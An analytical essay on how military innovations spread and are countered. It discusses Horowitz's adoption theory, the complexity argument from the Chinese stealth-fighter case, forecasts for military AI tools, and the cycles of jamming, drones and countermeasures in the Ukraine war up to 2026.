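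Horowitz replied in January 2015 that size was not part of his theory. He wrote that its main prediction was that groups founded before 1981, his date for the start of modern suicide bombing, would be less likely to adopt the tactic than groups founded later. He ran new tests with a different measure of age and without the groups that disappeared before 1987. He also pointed out that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets, such as police stations and bases, which have little to do with how many tanks an army owns.

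Gilli and Gilli answered that an army with more armoured vehicles will also use them to guard such places. That is plausible, but it makes their measure rather indirect. Their argument about the founding dates is stronger, because comparing groups founded before and after 1981 still can't separate the effect of flexibility from the example set by earlier bombers. They also found a footnote in which Horowitz himself had suggested that large groups might be slower to adopt, though he lacked the data to test this.

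The exchange removed the theory's best statistical support but did not refute it. Gilli and Gilli agree that organisational problems slow the spread of military innovations in general, and they drew on Horowitz's work in their research on drones. The case for the theory now depends mostly on historical evidence, the strongest of which is the history of aircraft carriers.

### Why advanced weapons became harder to copy

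Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that latecomers had an advantage around 1900 but no longer do with the most advanced weapons, because these have become far too complex. Scholars of international politics have often assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can learn from the leader's mistakes and avoid paying for research that leads nowhere.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each new part can interfere with any of the others, so an aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 possible pairs to consider, and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has grown even faster, from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

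Complexity makes copying harder because the copier needs laboratories, machine tools and skilled workers that civilian industry does not provide. Soviet spies obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

Second, much of the necessary knowledge is not written down. Engineers learn it by trial and error, and it is spread across thousands of people, so a stolen blueprint or a defector cannot supply it all. Even the original maker can lose it. When the United States wanted to refurbish some nuclear warheads, it could not reproduce a material it had made in the 1980s, because few records remained and almost all the experts had left. Relearning the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

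### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test this argument by comparing Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought with China's attempt to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005.

Germany seemed badly placed to catch up. It had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, feared that better battleships would cost too much and break up the political coalition that paid for them. The navy therefore ignored intelligence about the new British design and held back research on turbines and long-range guns.

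Germany still built comparable ships within three to five years. Krupp, the steel company, already made excellent armour, and civilian firms could supply much of the rest. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German ones hit their targets.

China had much more help. Its hackers obtained about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. It had access to the F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it bought engines and aircraft from Russia to study. From 2010 to 2015 it spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines.

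China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017 with underpowered engines and a shape that radar could detect more easily from the side and rear. One of the more advanced engines meant for it had exploded in a ground test in 2015. Copying saved little time, since the F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years from the start of the programme. It saved some money, as the J-20 cost an estimated $100 to $120 million and the F-22 about $143 million, a saving of 16 to 30%, although Gilli and Gilli put it at 14 to 20%.

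The contrast between three to five years for Germany and more than twenty for China is overstated, because the German figure is counted from when the British ship appeared and the Chinese one from when China began its own programme. If both are counted from when the original entered service, Germany took about three years to put its first comparable ship into service and China took twelve to field an inferior aircraft, which is still a large difference and supports the argument.

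The choice of weapon matters more, because a theory that explains stealth fighters well may not apply to simpler weapons. Horowitz had already called stealth an outlier that has been "uniquely difficult to copy" compared with other military technologies of the past few centuries.

A rival may also be able to counter a weapon without matching it. In Gady (2019), *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, the interviewer asked the Gillis about Chinese missiles that cost around a million dollars and threaten a $13 billion aircraft carrier. Mauro Gilli accepted the objection as valid but replied that China was building its own carriers, fighters and submarines, so it evidently did not think missiles were enough. He said in the same interview that the debate about drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". Azerbaijan's use of drones revived that debate the following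 year, and the complexity argument had offered little reason to expect that simple, disposable drones would become so important.

### Chinese fighters since 2019

Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article later that year, in an exchange with the Gillis published as *Correspondence* (2019). Another critic, Robert Farley, pointed out that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of every other country. The Gillis discussed his objection in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), published in The Diplomat.

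Later events have supported Farley's point. By 2021 China was flying J-20s with Chinese engines. In 2025 its newest aircraft carrier launched a second type of stealth fighter, the J-35, by electromagnetic catapult. The United States is the only other country to have developed two types of stealth fighter.

It is harder to judge whether the Chinese aircraft are as good as the American ones, because their radar signatures and software quality are secret. But even a somewhat inferior aircraft can matter if it is built in large numbers or exported. Asia Sentinel's *China's Copycat Fighter* argues that the J-35's reputation as a cheap copy of the F-35 could become its main selling point, since many countries want a stealth fighter that is "good enough" and comes with fewer political conditions.

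The Gillis claimed that China could not catch up quickly or cheaply, not that it would fail. They were right for at least the twelve years after 2005. They were less convincing when they suggested that the American advantage would not erode soon.

China may still lack the other half of what Horowitz's theory requires. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), the analyst Ecklebe thinks Chinese experts overemphasize technology when they explain American success with stealth. China has therefore invested in its own stealth aircraft and in sensors to detect those of other countries. If Ecklebe is right, China has copied the aircraft better than the way the United States uses them.

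### Horowitz's forecast for narrow AI

In his 2018 article, Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, because it can improve many different weapons without being one itself. He did not think anyone had yet used it in a way that counted as a major military innovation. He thought the speed at which its military uses spread would depend on where the technology came from.

In his first scenario, military AI closely follows commercial AI. The same kind of algorithm can tag holiday photos or pick out vehicles in drone footage, and companies around the world have reasons to develop it. Researchers publish their methods, and some companies give away their tools, as Google did with its machine-learning software TensorFlow in 2015. So leads are short, and many countries can compete. Since everyone's systems are about equally good, armed forces may try to win by having more of them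 or using them more cleverly.

In the second scenario, the most important uses, such as coordinating a whole battle, have no close civilian equivalent. An algorithm that does this may depend on classified research, and it has to withstand jamming, hacking and deception. Rivals would have to steal it or work it out themselves, so the first user would keep its lead longer. Competition would mostly be among the countries that are already strongest, such as the United States, China and Russia.

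Computing costs could also limit how many countries can create the best systems. Training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of computing power, much more than running the finished program, and may be too expensive for most countries. But the finished program is software, so it can spread easily if someone sells, publishes or steals a copy.

Gilli and Gilli are closer to the second scenario. They expect AI to make weapons more complex and therefore harder to imitate. In War on the Rocks, they extend the argument to unmanned aircraft, where a tiny mistake can make the whole system fail. This is a good reason to expect advanced stealth drones to spread slowly, but it is less relevant to cheap drones that are worth buying even if they fail one time in three.

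Both scenarios can come true, each for different tools. Horowitz also expected armed forces to have trouble reorganising in either case, and since 2023 rival forces have generally acquired AI software faster than they have learned to make full use of it.

### Technologies that pay off late

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe take the comparison with electricity further in *Engines of Power* (2023). Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving and comes to be used throughout the economy. Ding and Dafoe argue that most theories of military innovation deal with narrower inventions, such as the aircraft carrier or the atomic bomb. They argue that general-purpose technologies, by contrast, have broad but delayed effects on military power, many of them indirect, because the technology first has to make civilian industry more productive.

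When factories first adopted electricity, many owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. The delay came from the need for new machines, new buildings and many people who understood electricity.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that states with a strong industrial base in the technology, including many engineers who can apply it, benefit most. On this view, inventing the best algorithm matters less than being able to use good ones throughout the armed forces and the economy. This is compatible with Horowitz's first scenario, because a single AI tool may spread within months even if AI as a whole takes decades to change how wars are fought.

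But a state that gains its main advantage in thirty years may have to fight a war in five, and a cheap guidance program could matter a great deal in it.

### Three AI tools scored

Horowitz's theory can give different predictions for different narrow tools. To avoid circular reasoning, the scores below depend on what each tool requires, not on how far it has spread.

The first tool is a guidance module, a small computer and camera that keep a drone on target during the last part of its flight. The second is a target-selection system, which searches images and other data for possible targets and ranks them for human officers. The third is an automated planning staff, which drafts operations, assigns units and revises the plan as the battle changes.

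| Tool | Hardware cost | Commercial basis | Organisational disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance module | Low | Strong | Low |
| Target-selection system | Medium | Mixed | Low to medium |
| Automated planning staff | Medium to high | Mixed | High |

The guidance module uses ordinary electronics and the same kind of software that lets a consumer drone follow a cyclist. A drone unit can add it without changing who commands, who gets promoted or what the unit is for. The theory therefore predicts that the module will spread very fast, including to armed groups, and that whoever fields it first will have a short lead.

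Target selection is harder to score. Image recognition has a strong commercial basis, but a targeting system also needs satellites or drones to collect images, secure links to transmit them and examples of military targets to train on. Horowitz considers Project Maven, an American programme that analyses drone video, fairly easy to adopt because it helps analysts do their existing job and threatens nobody's status. Adoption is more disruptive if officers have to approve targets much faster than before. The theory predicts that states with good sensors will adopt such systems fairly quickly, while poorer states and armed groups will be able to copy the software but will have much less data to use with it.

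An automated planning staff can use commercial language models for much of its work, but training a specialised system for tasks that civilian companies don't do, such as coordinating air strikes, could be expensive. The larger obstacle is that an automated staff would take over work that senior officers spent their careers learning, and a force would need new specialists, training and promotion rules. Horowitz notes that the US Navy failed to fund the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, and instead chose a refuelling drone that would support its existing fighters. He suspects that bureaucratic resistance was part of the reason. An automated staff could meet more resistance because it would threaten far more careers than the X-47B did.

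The theory predicts that planning staffs will spread slowest and give the longest lead, though not necessarily to the country that invents them. A less established force could overtake the inventor, as the Japanese and American navies overtook the British.

The theory predicts that guidance modules will spread first and automated planning staffs last, but it doesn't predict when. If most armies reorganise around automated planning before they learn to copy a guidance module, the theory is wrong about AI.

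## Ukraine, February 2022 to mid-2024: jamming against guided weapons

Horowitz's theory is about who can copy an innovation, but after invading Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russia more often countered Ukraine's new weapons than copied them. Most of these weapons depended on radio signals, either to find their position or to receive a pilot's commands. Russia entered the war with five electronic warfare brigades, whose job was to jam, fake or intercept such signals.

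### Bayraktar drones

A Bayraktar TB2 should be easy to shoot down. Bronk writes in *Why hasn't Russia been able to stop Ukraine's drone attacks?* that it cruises at 80 miles per hour and carries up to four small laser-guided bombs.

*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting*, a study by Zabrodskyi et al. for the London defence institute RUSI, traces the TB2 drone's early success to Russian mistakes. Russia's opening missile strikes hit about 75% of Ukraine's stationary air-defence sites but only about 10% of the mobile ones, yet Russian commanders assumed the strikes had worked. Russian ground columns advanced without proper air-defence cover, and their air-defence crews had orders to assume aircraft overhead were friendly. TB2s could therefore attack even columns that had anti-aircraft weapons.

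Russia began to correct this on the third day. By about the tenth day, dense jamming and air defences had made drone strikes impossible over much of the battlefield. Ukraine kept using TB2s where the defences were thin, and later used them mostly to find targets. The TB2's advantage lasted about ten days over much of the front, rather than six months.

Badhwar's *Tilting the scales* reports that early in the war Russia's jamming also disabled the cheap commercial radios its own troops were using, so Russia had to scale it back. When the fighting moved to the Donbas region in the east that spring, Russia set up as many as ten jamming systems per 20 kilometres of front. Ukraine lost around 90% of the drones it used between the invasion and early summer. A quadcopter lasted about three flights on average, and only a third of drone missions succeeded.

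### How to drown out or fake a satellite signal

A satellite navigation receiver picks up time signals from several satellites. The delay of each signal gives the distance to that satellite, and the distances together give the receiver's position.

These signals are very weak when they reach the ground. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres above the Earth, and a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a jammer 20 kilometres away transmits noise as powerfully as the satellite transmits its signal, the noise arrives (20,000 ÷ 20)² = 1,000,000 times as strong. Receivers can pick a known signal pattern out of a lot of noise, but not out of that much.

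The other method is spoofing, in which the attacker transmits a fake satellite signal that is stronger than the real one and carries a false time and location. The receiver then calculates a wrong position, whereas noise would stop it from calculating one at all.

Most guided weapons also carry an inertial navigation system, which measures acceleration and turns to work out the weapon's position. Jamming can't affect it, but its errors add up. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts a weapon half a metre off after ten seconds and 18 metres off after a minute. A jammed weapon therefore tends to miss by more the longer it flies.

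### Excalibur: from 70% to 6%

Excalibur is an American artillery shell with satellite and inertial guidance. Ukraine received its first shells in March 2022, and a year later they suddenly started to miss, according to The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*.

*Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (Watling and Sylvia, 2025) reports that the shells hit their targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used them, and that most misses were due to wrongly reported coordinates. By August 2023, Russian electronic warfare had cut the hit rate to 6%.

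Patt (2024), a technology specialist at the Hudson Institute, gave the same two percentages to a US congressional subcommittee in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* and said the fall took six weeks. He credited the example to Watling, so his testimony does not independently confirm the figures. Watling's evidence came from interviews with Ukrainian personnel, according to Badhwar.

Separate Ukrainian military assessments, obtained by The Washington Post, put the hit rate at over 50% in early 2023 and below 10% several months later. These figures count only observed hits and misses. The final rate is uncertain because crews fired far fewer shells towards the end and many of those went unobserved.

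The sources agree that fewer than one shell in ten was hitting by the end. They disagree about how fast the hit rate fell. They also disagree about the starting rate, perhaps because the Ukrainian assessments begin later. Six weeks may be the length of the steepest decline, but it can't be the shell's whole useful life, since the shell had worked for about a year.

At a 70% hit rate, a crew needs an average of 1.4 shells for each hit, compared with almost 17 at 6%. Excalibur also takes more calculation and programming than an ordinary shell, and most crews had stopped using it before the United States stopped sending it.

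### HIMARS rockets and guided bombs

HIMARS is an American truck-mounted launcher whose guided rockets fly about 80 kilometres. Ukraine began using it in June 2022 against the depots that supplied Russian artillery in the Donbas. Russian guns were firing around 20,000 rounds a day, and the ammunition came by rail to places Ukraine had already mapped. According to Zabrodskyi et al., the Russian offensive in the Donbas ended when HIMARS and a similar launcher, the M270, arrived.

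Russia started moving its depots back in late April, before HIMARS arrived, because older Ukrainian rockets and missiles were already hitting them, though HIMARS often gets the credit. It first moved them more than 50 kilometres from the front and later more than 100, probably in part because the later distance is just beyond the reach of HIMARS. Moving a depot reduces the harm from accurate rockets without any jamming, but it also slows supply, because a truck that has to drive twice as far delivers roughly half as much in a day.

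Reports that Russia was jamming the rockets appeared in May 2023, eleven months after Ukraine first used them. Ukrainian officials disagree about how much the jamming mattered. One told The Washington Post that HIMARS became "completely ineffective" in the second year. Another said the rockets still worked but could miss by 15 metres or more, which is enough to put a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge into the water. Badhwar points to new videos of successful strikes as evidence that the rockets were still useful. The videos rule out complete failure but can't show how many rockets missed.

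The United States supplied software patches. Ukraine sent drones to destroy known jammers before a strike and fired more rockets at each target. If each rocket has a 50% chance of hitting and the misses are independent, three rockets have an 87.5% chance of at least one hit. Under jamming, the misses are probably not independent, because one jammer can divert the whole salvo. At Bakhmut, a Ukrainian battalion commander watching a strike through a drone camera saw every rocket miss.

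American JDAM kits, which turn ordinary bombs into satellite-guided ones, had a similar history but recovered better. Ukraine first used them in February 2023. A Ukrainian spokesperson praised their accuracy in March, but in April leaked documents showed that American officials were worried about jamming, according to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*. Some bombs landed more than a kilometre from their targets. The United States delivered a more jam-resistant version in May, and Russia stepped up its jamming. The hit rate was lowest in July but was still above 60% for much of the year.

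Another satellite-guided bomb, the GBU-39, hit its target almost 90% of the time, while a version launched from the ground by rocket mostly failed. Badhwar suggests the ground-launched bomb flies farther through jamming, so errors in its inertial navigation have more time to build up. But the Pentagon's head of acquisition, apparently speaking of this weapon, also blamed tactical and logistical problems.

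A strong jamming transmitter gives away its own position. In May 2024 the US Air Force ordered $23.5 million worth of seekers that would let Ukraine's JDAMs home in on the jamming signal.

### FPV drones and jammers in the trenches

An FPV drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies using live video from its camera and usually crashes into the target. It needs one radio link for the pilot's commands and another to send the video back.

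A jammer has to overpower the pilot's commands at the drone to block them. Suppose the pilot is 5 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 500 metres from it. With equal transmitters, the jammer's signal arrives (5,000 ÷ 500)² = 100 times as strong, so a jammer with a hundredth of the pilot's power can match the pilot's signal. The jammer's advantage grows as the drone attacks, because the drone flies away from its pilot and towards the jammer. A small device in a trench can therefore protect that trench, though not much beyond it.

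To block the video, a jammer has to overpower it at the pilot's receiver, which is usually farther from the jammer than the drone is. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes Russian jammers that work from high ground well behind the front. A Ukrainian engineer said they are meant to blind the pilot by filling the screen with static, not to take control of the drone. One of Molloy's interviewees said that anyone with a portable receiver on the right frequency could also watch simple analogue video and see what the drone was about to hit.

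Drone operators can evade jamming by changing frequency. In 2023 FPV drones mainly used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, and a jammer built for those bands has little effect on a drone that uses another. But the drone has to transmit, so the enemy can search for the new frequency. It can also find the frequency by examining a crashed drone, and then adjust its jammers. Patt told Congress that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before someone has to reprogram or replace it. Units that could reprogram their own drones had a success rate of about 50%, while those that relied on companies for changes struggled to reach 20%.

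In frequency hopping, the drone and its controller jump between frequencies in a shared pattern, so the jammer has to follow them or cover the whole range. A jammer that spreads the same power over 900 megahertz instead of 45 has a twentieth of the strength at each frequency. Molloy reports that by 2025 FPV drones used frequencies from 300 or 400 up to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side had enough jammers to cover them all.

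By 2024 Ukraine estimated that Russia had at least one anti-drone system for every platoon, a unit of a few dozen soldiers. Badhwar writes that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month to these systems and larger jammers. In *Modern Positional Warfare and How to Win It* (2023), Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, listed stronger electronic warfare among the five things Ukraine needed to break the deadlock at the front.

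FPV drones remained useful despite jamming, but jammers shortened the time each radio stayed effective. Both sides later turned to drones guided by cable or onboard software.

### The Black Sea

Russia found no comparable countermeasure at sea. On 13 April 2022 Ukrainian Neptune missiles sank the cruiser Moskva, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The ship's radar was stowed when the missiles hit.

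The Neptune is an anti-ship missile that Ukraine fires from trucks on the coast. It flies just above the waves and has a range of up to 280 kilometres. Ukraine had few of them, but deliveries of Harpoons, a similar Western missile, made up for the shortage. Most of Russia's fleet moved farther from the Ukrainian coast and could no longer threaten to land troops there. It could still fire missiles at Ukrainian cities, and its blockade still cut off Ukraine's ports.

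Ukraine then attacked the fleet in its harbours. In October 2022 it sent remote-controlled boats full of explosives into Sevastopol, the fleet's main base in Crimea. In September 2023 cruise missiles hit two vessels in dry dock there and the fleet's headquarters. Russia moved many of its most valuable ships east to Novorossiysk. In February 2024 drone boats sank a missile corvette, the Ivanovets, and a landing ship, the Caesar Kunikov.

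By then, merchant ships were sailing from Odesa again, along a route Ukraine had opened close to the western shore in August 2023. Russia had not regained its position in the western Black Sea by mid-2024, although its ships and submarines continued to fire missiles from farther away.

### Why the advantage at sea lasted longer

| Ukrainian advantage | First success | Counter | Length | What remained |
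|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar strikes | February 2022 | March to August 2022 | 10 days to 6 months | Finding targets where defences were thin |
| Excalibur | Spring 2022 | March to August 2023 | 12 to 17 months | Almost nothing |
| HIMARS accuracy | June 2022 | From May 2023 | About 11 months | A useful weapon that needed more rockets per target |
| FPV drone on a given frequency | 2023 | Adjusted jammers | About 3 months | The same drone with a new radio |
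| Missiles and drone boats in the Black Sea | April 2022 | None by mid-2024 | More than 26 months | Most of the effect |

Exposure to jamming explains part of this. Excalibur depended heavily on satellite signals and lost almost all its effectiveness. The British Storm Shadow cruise missile, which also compares the ground below with a stored map, suffered less from jamming. But the GBU-39 also uses satellite guidance, and it worked nearly every time. Drone boats need a radio link too, but many used satellite antennas that point at the sky, away from jammers on ships or the shore.

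The effort needed to counter each weapon varied more. To stop the Bayraktars, Russia mostly had to organise air defences and jammers it already owned. Against FPV drones, it could hand out small jammers or retune them. To protect a fleet from both missiles and drone boats, it had to guard every ship and harbour all the time, and after a single failure it could lose a warship that takes years to replace.

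Geography made those losses worse. Turkey closed the straits into the Black Sea to Russian and Ukrainian warships in February 2022, so Russia could not send replacements from its other fleets. Large ships also can't hide in villages, as tanks can. Russia could still launch missiles from the eastern Black Sea, which gave it less reason to risk coming back. Geography probably mattered most, but one naval campaign against a fleet that made its own mistakes is not enough to separate the effects of geography and cost.

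The United States kept updating JDAM, which is why it recovered and Excalibur did not. The other factors do not explain the difference, since both weapons depended on satellites and faced the same jammers. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2024 that they had reported Excalibur's problems to Washington and received no answer. They expected the weapons that still worked to lose their effectiveness within a year.

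## Ukraine, mid-2024 to 2026: cable-guided, autonomous and interceptor drones

By mid-2024 FPV drones needed new frequencies every few months to escape jamming, and over the next year they spread across more of the radio spectrum than the jammers could cover. Molloy reports that some drones carry Ukrainian SIM cards so that pilots can steer them over the mobile phone network. A defender cannot jam that network without also cutting off other phones nearby.

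All these links still use radio, and an opponent with enough of the right jammers can block them. From 2024, drones appeared that needed no radio link, or could lose it and still hit their targets.

### Drones steered through a cable

A fibre-optic drone unspools a glass fibre about as thin as a hair as it flies. The pilot's commands and the camera's picture travel through the fibre as light, so radio jamming cannot block them. The drone also gives off no radio signal that would warn the enemy it is coming.

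Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on military radio, documented Russian drones of this kind on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainians built their own version a week later. A drone manufacturer interviewed by Molloy says his company had already made one in 2022, but the fibre was too expensive then. A 500-metre spool cost $1,000, so enough for a 20-kilometre flight would have cost $40,000. Both sides bought their spools from China, and Ukrainian production of the fibre, the drone's most important part, grew from nothing only in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine took a year or so to make it in quantity, much longer than it took to copy the drone.

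In January 2026 cable-guided drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres. Some have since reached 40 to 50, and Russia is reportedly extending the range to 65 to hit supply routes. The cable also lets a pilot fly a drone down a stairwell into a basement, where a radio signal would fade. Some pilots land the drone beside a road, wait for a vehicle and take off again to hit it. Ukrainian crews often send a cable-guided drone first to destroy the jammer so that radio-controlled drones can follow.

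The spool is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the fibre catches on trees. In the overgrown parts of Russia's Kursk region, Russian drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot them down with shotguns. Drones are much harder to hit in the open. A drone flying at 60 kilometres per hour covers 300 metres in 18 seconds, and one soldier told Molloy that hitting it with a rifle at that distance is nearly impossible. Around Pokrovsk, a city in the Donbas, so much fibre lay on the ground that it wrapped around the running gear of vehicles and stopped them.

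### Finishing the attack without the pilot

A jammer in a trench is most effective in the last few hundred metres of a radio-controlled drone's approach, when the drone most needs its pilot. Terminal guidance lets an onboard computer complete the attack instead. The pilot marks the target in the video while the link still works. The computer then looks for the same patch of the picture in each new frame, measures how far it has moved from the centre, and steers to bring it back.

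Suppose jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot when the drone is 500 metres from a truck. At 60 kilometres per hour, the drone needs another 30 seconds to reach it. A truck driving at 30 kilometres per hour moves 250 metres in that time, so a drone that held its course would miss. A drone that tracks the truck with its camera can follow it.

Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn say in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* that Ukraine's TFL-1 system works this way and survives Russian electronic warfare. They give no hit rates, so it can't be compared with Excalibur on that measure. Terminal guidance also doesn't help a pilot who loses the link before finding a target. The camera has to see the target and can lose it behind smoke or trees, so the defender's best response is to hide, as it was before jammers existed.

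### Interceptors against Shahed drones

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that flies hundreds of kilometres. Russia calls its version the Geran-2 and sends it in waves against Ukrainian cities and power stations. Each drone costs about $35,000, while an air-defence missile can cost from hundreds of thousands to several million dollars.

Around 2023 a Ukrainian instructor suggested hunting drones with other drones, and the soldiers who heard the idea thought it was impossible. In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit used an FPV drone to destroy a fixed-wing drone in the air for the first time. Purpose-built interceptors now cost $1,000 to $5,000. Four of the most expensive cost $20,000, which is less than the price of a Shahed, so the defender would spend less than the attacker even if three out of four missed, whereas in the Red Sea the cost comparison favoured the attacker.

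Interceptors also brought down many of the drones Russia used to find targets at the front. Russia then built its own interceptors, and Ukraine had to start protecting its reconnaissance drones.

Russia's main response to interceptors in its long-range attacks was to use faster drones. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres per hour, starting 5 kilometres behind a propeller drone flying at 180, would catch it in two and a half minutes. It could never catch a jet-powered drone flying at 400 from behind, so the crew would have to be ahead of the drone and launch in time to meet it.

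In May 2026, Ukraine stopped 92% of Shahed-type drones. In the last week of November, Russia launched fewer attack drones than in any of the previous thirteen weeks, but more of them had jet engines and a larger share got through, according to *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, from the newsletter Jomini of the West (2026). Ukraine said it stopped 83% of all drones and more than three quarters of the jet-powered ones in early December, according to an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Grenada Chronicle as *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026).

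If these figures are comparable, the share of drones getting through has roughly doubled, from 8% to 17%. But they may cover different types of drone, and jet engines may not be the only cause of the rise, since Ukraine's air defences were also under strain. The interceptors are less effective than they were but far from obsolete.

### How many drones Ukraine builds

Much of what outsiders know about how these devices are used comes from Molloy's study for the Australian Army. Molloy interviewed 38 people for up to an hour each, including Ukrainian soldiers, Ukrainian manufacturers and Australian officials. Interviews are a good way to learn how crews use a drone and what goes wrong, such as vehicles getting tangled in fibre, but a poor way to measure hit rates or production.

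The study's numbers need checking. Molloy writes that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and that more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Molloy calls this an increase of 900 per cent, but it is a 900-fold increase. An increase of 900 per cent would have brought output to only 50,000. Molloy also describes drones as twice as lethal as all other Ukrainian weapons combined, but if they cause 80 per cent of casualties, as the study says, they are four times as lethal.

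Horowitz and colleagues estimate that Ukraine made four million robotic and autonomous systems of all kinds in 2025, which is fewer than Molloy's count of FPV drones alone. The army used somewhat more than 200,000 drones a month that year, or about 2.4 million in total, a little over half the production Molloy reports. The rest may have been in storage or defective, or the production figures may partly reflect factories' capacity rather than their output.

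The scale is enormous by any of these counts, but growth has slowed. Horowitz and colleagues expected five to six million systems in 2026. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister said in June that industry could make 20 million a year if allies paid for them. Ukraine also became less dependent on China. Nearly all Ukrainian drones contained Chinese parts in the first year of the war, compared with about 38% in 2025.

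### Fog and thermal cameras, late 2025

By 2025 Russia had adapted to Ukrainian drones by mostly holding back its armoured vehicles and sending soldiers forward on foot in scattered groups, some of which slipped between Ukrainian positions. This saved vehicles, but troops on foot could not advance far after breaking through.

Most Ukrainian drones still had ordinary daylight cameras, so in October 2025 Russian units began waiting for thick fog to attack with vehicles again. In early November a mechanised force drove through Ukrainian lines around Pokrovsk in fog, which hastened the collapse of the city's defences.

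Ukraine responded by fitting many of its small drones with thermal cameras, which detect the heat of an engine or a body and can see through fog that blocks a daylight camera. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front every day, found that Russia's average gains over a week peaked at about 27 square miles a day on 1 and 2 December. By the end of the month, they had fallen to four square miles a day.

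The journalist David Axe, writing for CEPA, another Washington think tank, credits the new cameras with this decline. The timing only partly fits, because Russian gains kept growing for about four weeks after the advance into Pokrovsk. Axe also doesn't say how many drones had thermal cameras at each point. Russia had 35,000 soldiers killed or wounded in December, which would have slowed its advance with or without better cameras.

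Fog still helped Russia a year later. On 13 November 2026, Russian troops attacked in fog towards the cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. Ukraine's drone forces counted 437 soldiers hit that day, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). Some of the drop may reflect hits that crews could not confirm. But the count fell by 36% on a day when a Russian attack should have given them more targets than usual, so thermal cameras evidently did not fully overcome the fog.

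### Starlink, February 2026

Ukraine's army had relied since 2022 on SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which provide fast internet almost anywhere. Russian troops had also obtained terminals and used them to connect command posts and steer drones. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian use of the service. Ukraine registered its own terminals so that only approved ones would work.

Russian units looked for substitutes, including ground radio relays and Russia's own communications satellites, but these were worse than Starlink for flying drones. Russia's main communications satellites orbit at about 36,000 kilometres, so a signal takes 0.24 seconds to travel up and back down. The video reaches the pilot with that delay, and each command takes another 0.24 seconds to reach the drone. During the combined delay of about half a second, a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour travels 13 metres.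 Starlink satellites orbit at about 550 kilometres, where the delay due to distance is under a hundredth of a second.

Russia lost this capability almost immediately because it had never controlled it. Ukraine only had to persuade a company, not invent a jammer or copy anything. Ukraine is exposed to the same danger, and Horowitz and colleagues list Starlink among the suppliers it cannot fully count on. Psaropoulos (2026) reports in *Russia lost 68,000 troops in November to seize 20 sq km* that restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, were hampering Ukraine's air defence in December 2026.

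### How long is a cycle?

Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, concluded in the summer of 2025 that each side took two weeks to three months to develop new drones and defences. The war correspondent David Kirichenko said the cycle usually took a few months and sometimes a few weeks. Another estimate puts Russia three to six months behind Ukraine. Molloy says a major modification to a long-range drone takes four to six weeks.

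Bendett and Kirichenko follow the war closely, but their estimates are expert judgements, not averages of dated cases. The estimates also cover different tasks. Retuning a radio, developing a defence and copying a rival's drone for a whole army need not take equally long.

Axe says development in the war is 12 times faster than an American cycle of three or four years. That implies a cycle of three to four months, around the slow end of Bendett's range. A two-week cycle would be 78 to 104 times faster than the American one.

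The better-dated exchanges since 2024 give a rough check.

| New device or method | First success | Reply | Time to the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable-guided drones (Russia) | March 2024 | Ukrainian copy | 1 week for the drone, about a year for large-scale fibre production |
| Cable-guided drones (both sides) | March 2024 | Shotguns and nets, but no general counter | More than 32 months |
| Vehicle attacks in fog (Russia) | October 2025 | Thermal cameras | 2 to 3 months, and only partial |
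| Interceptor drones (Ukraine) | February 2024 | Jet-powered attack drones | Under 3 years, and only partial |

The fog episode fits the estimates well. Cable-guided drones and interceptors stayed effective much longer, because the opponent could not counter them by changing a frequency or a camera. But these are the successes people remember. Many other devices presumably failed within weeks, and nobody recorded the dates, so the table is weak evidence of how long the average device stayed effective.

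### The Black Sea since mid-2024

Ukraine has kept its advantage at sea through each of these exchanges. Russia had used helicopters and planes to hunt the drone boats, so Ukraine armed some of the boats with anti-aircraft missiles, which shot down a Russian helicopter and, in 2025, Su-30 fighters. Newer boats launch small drones against radars on the shore.

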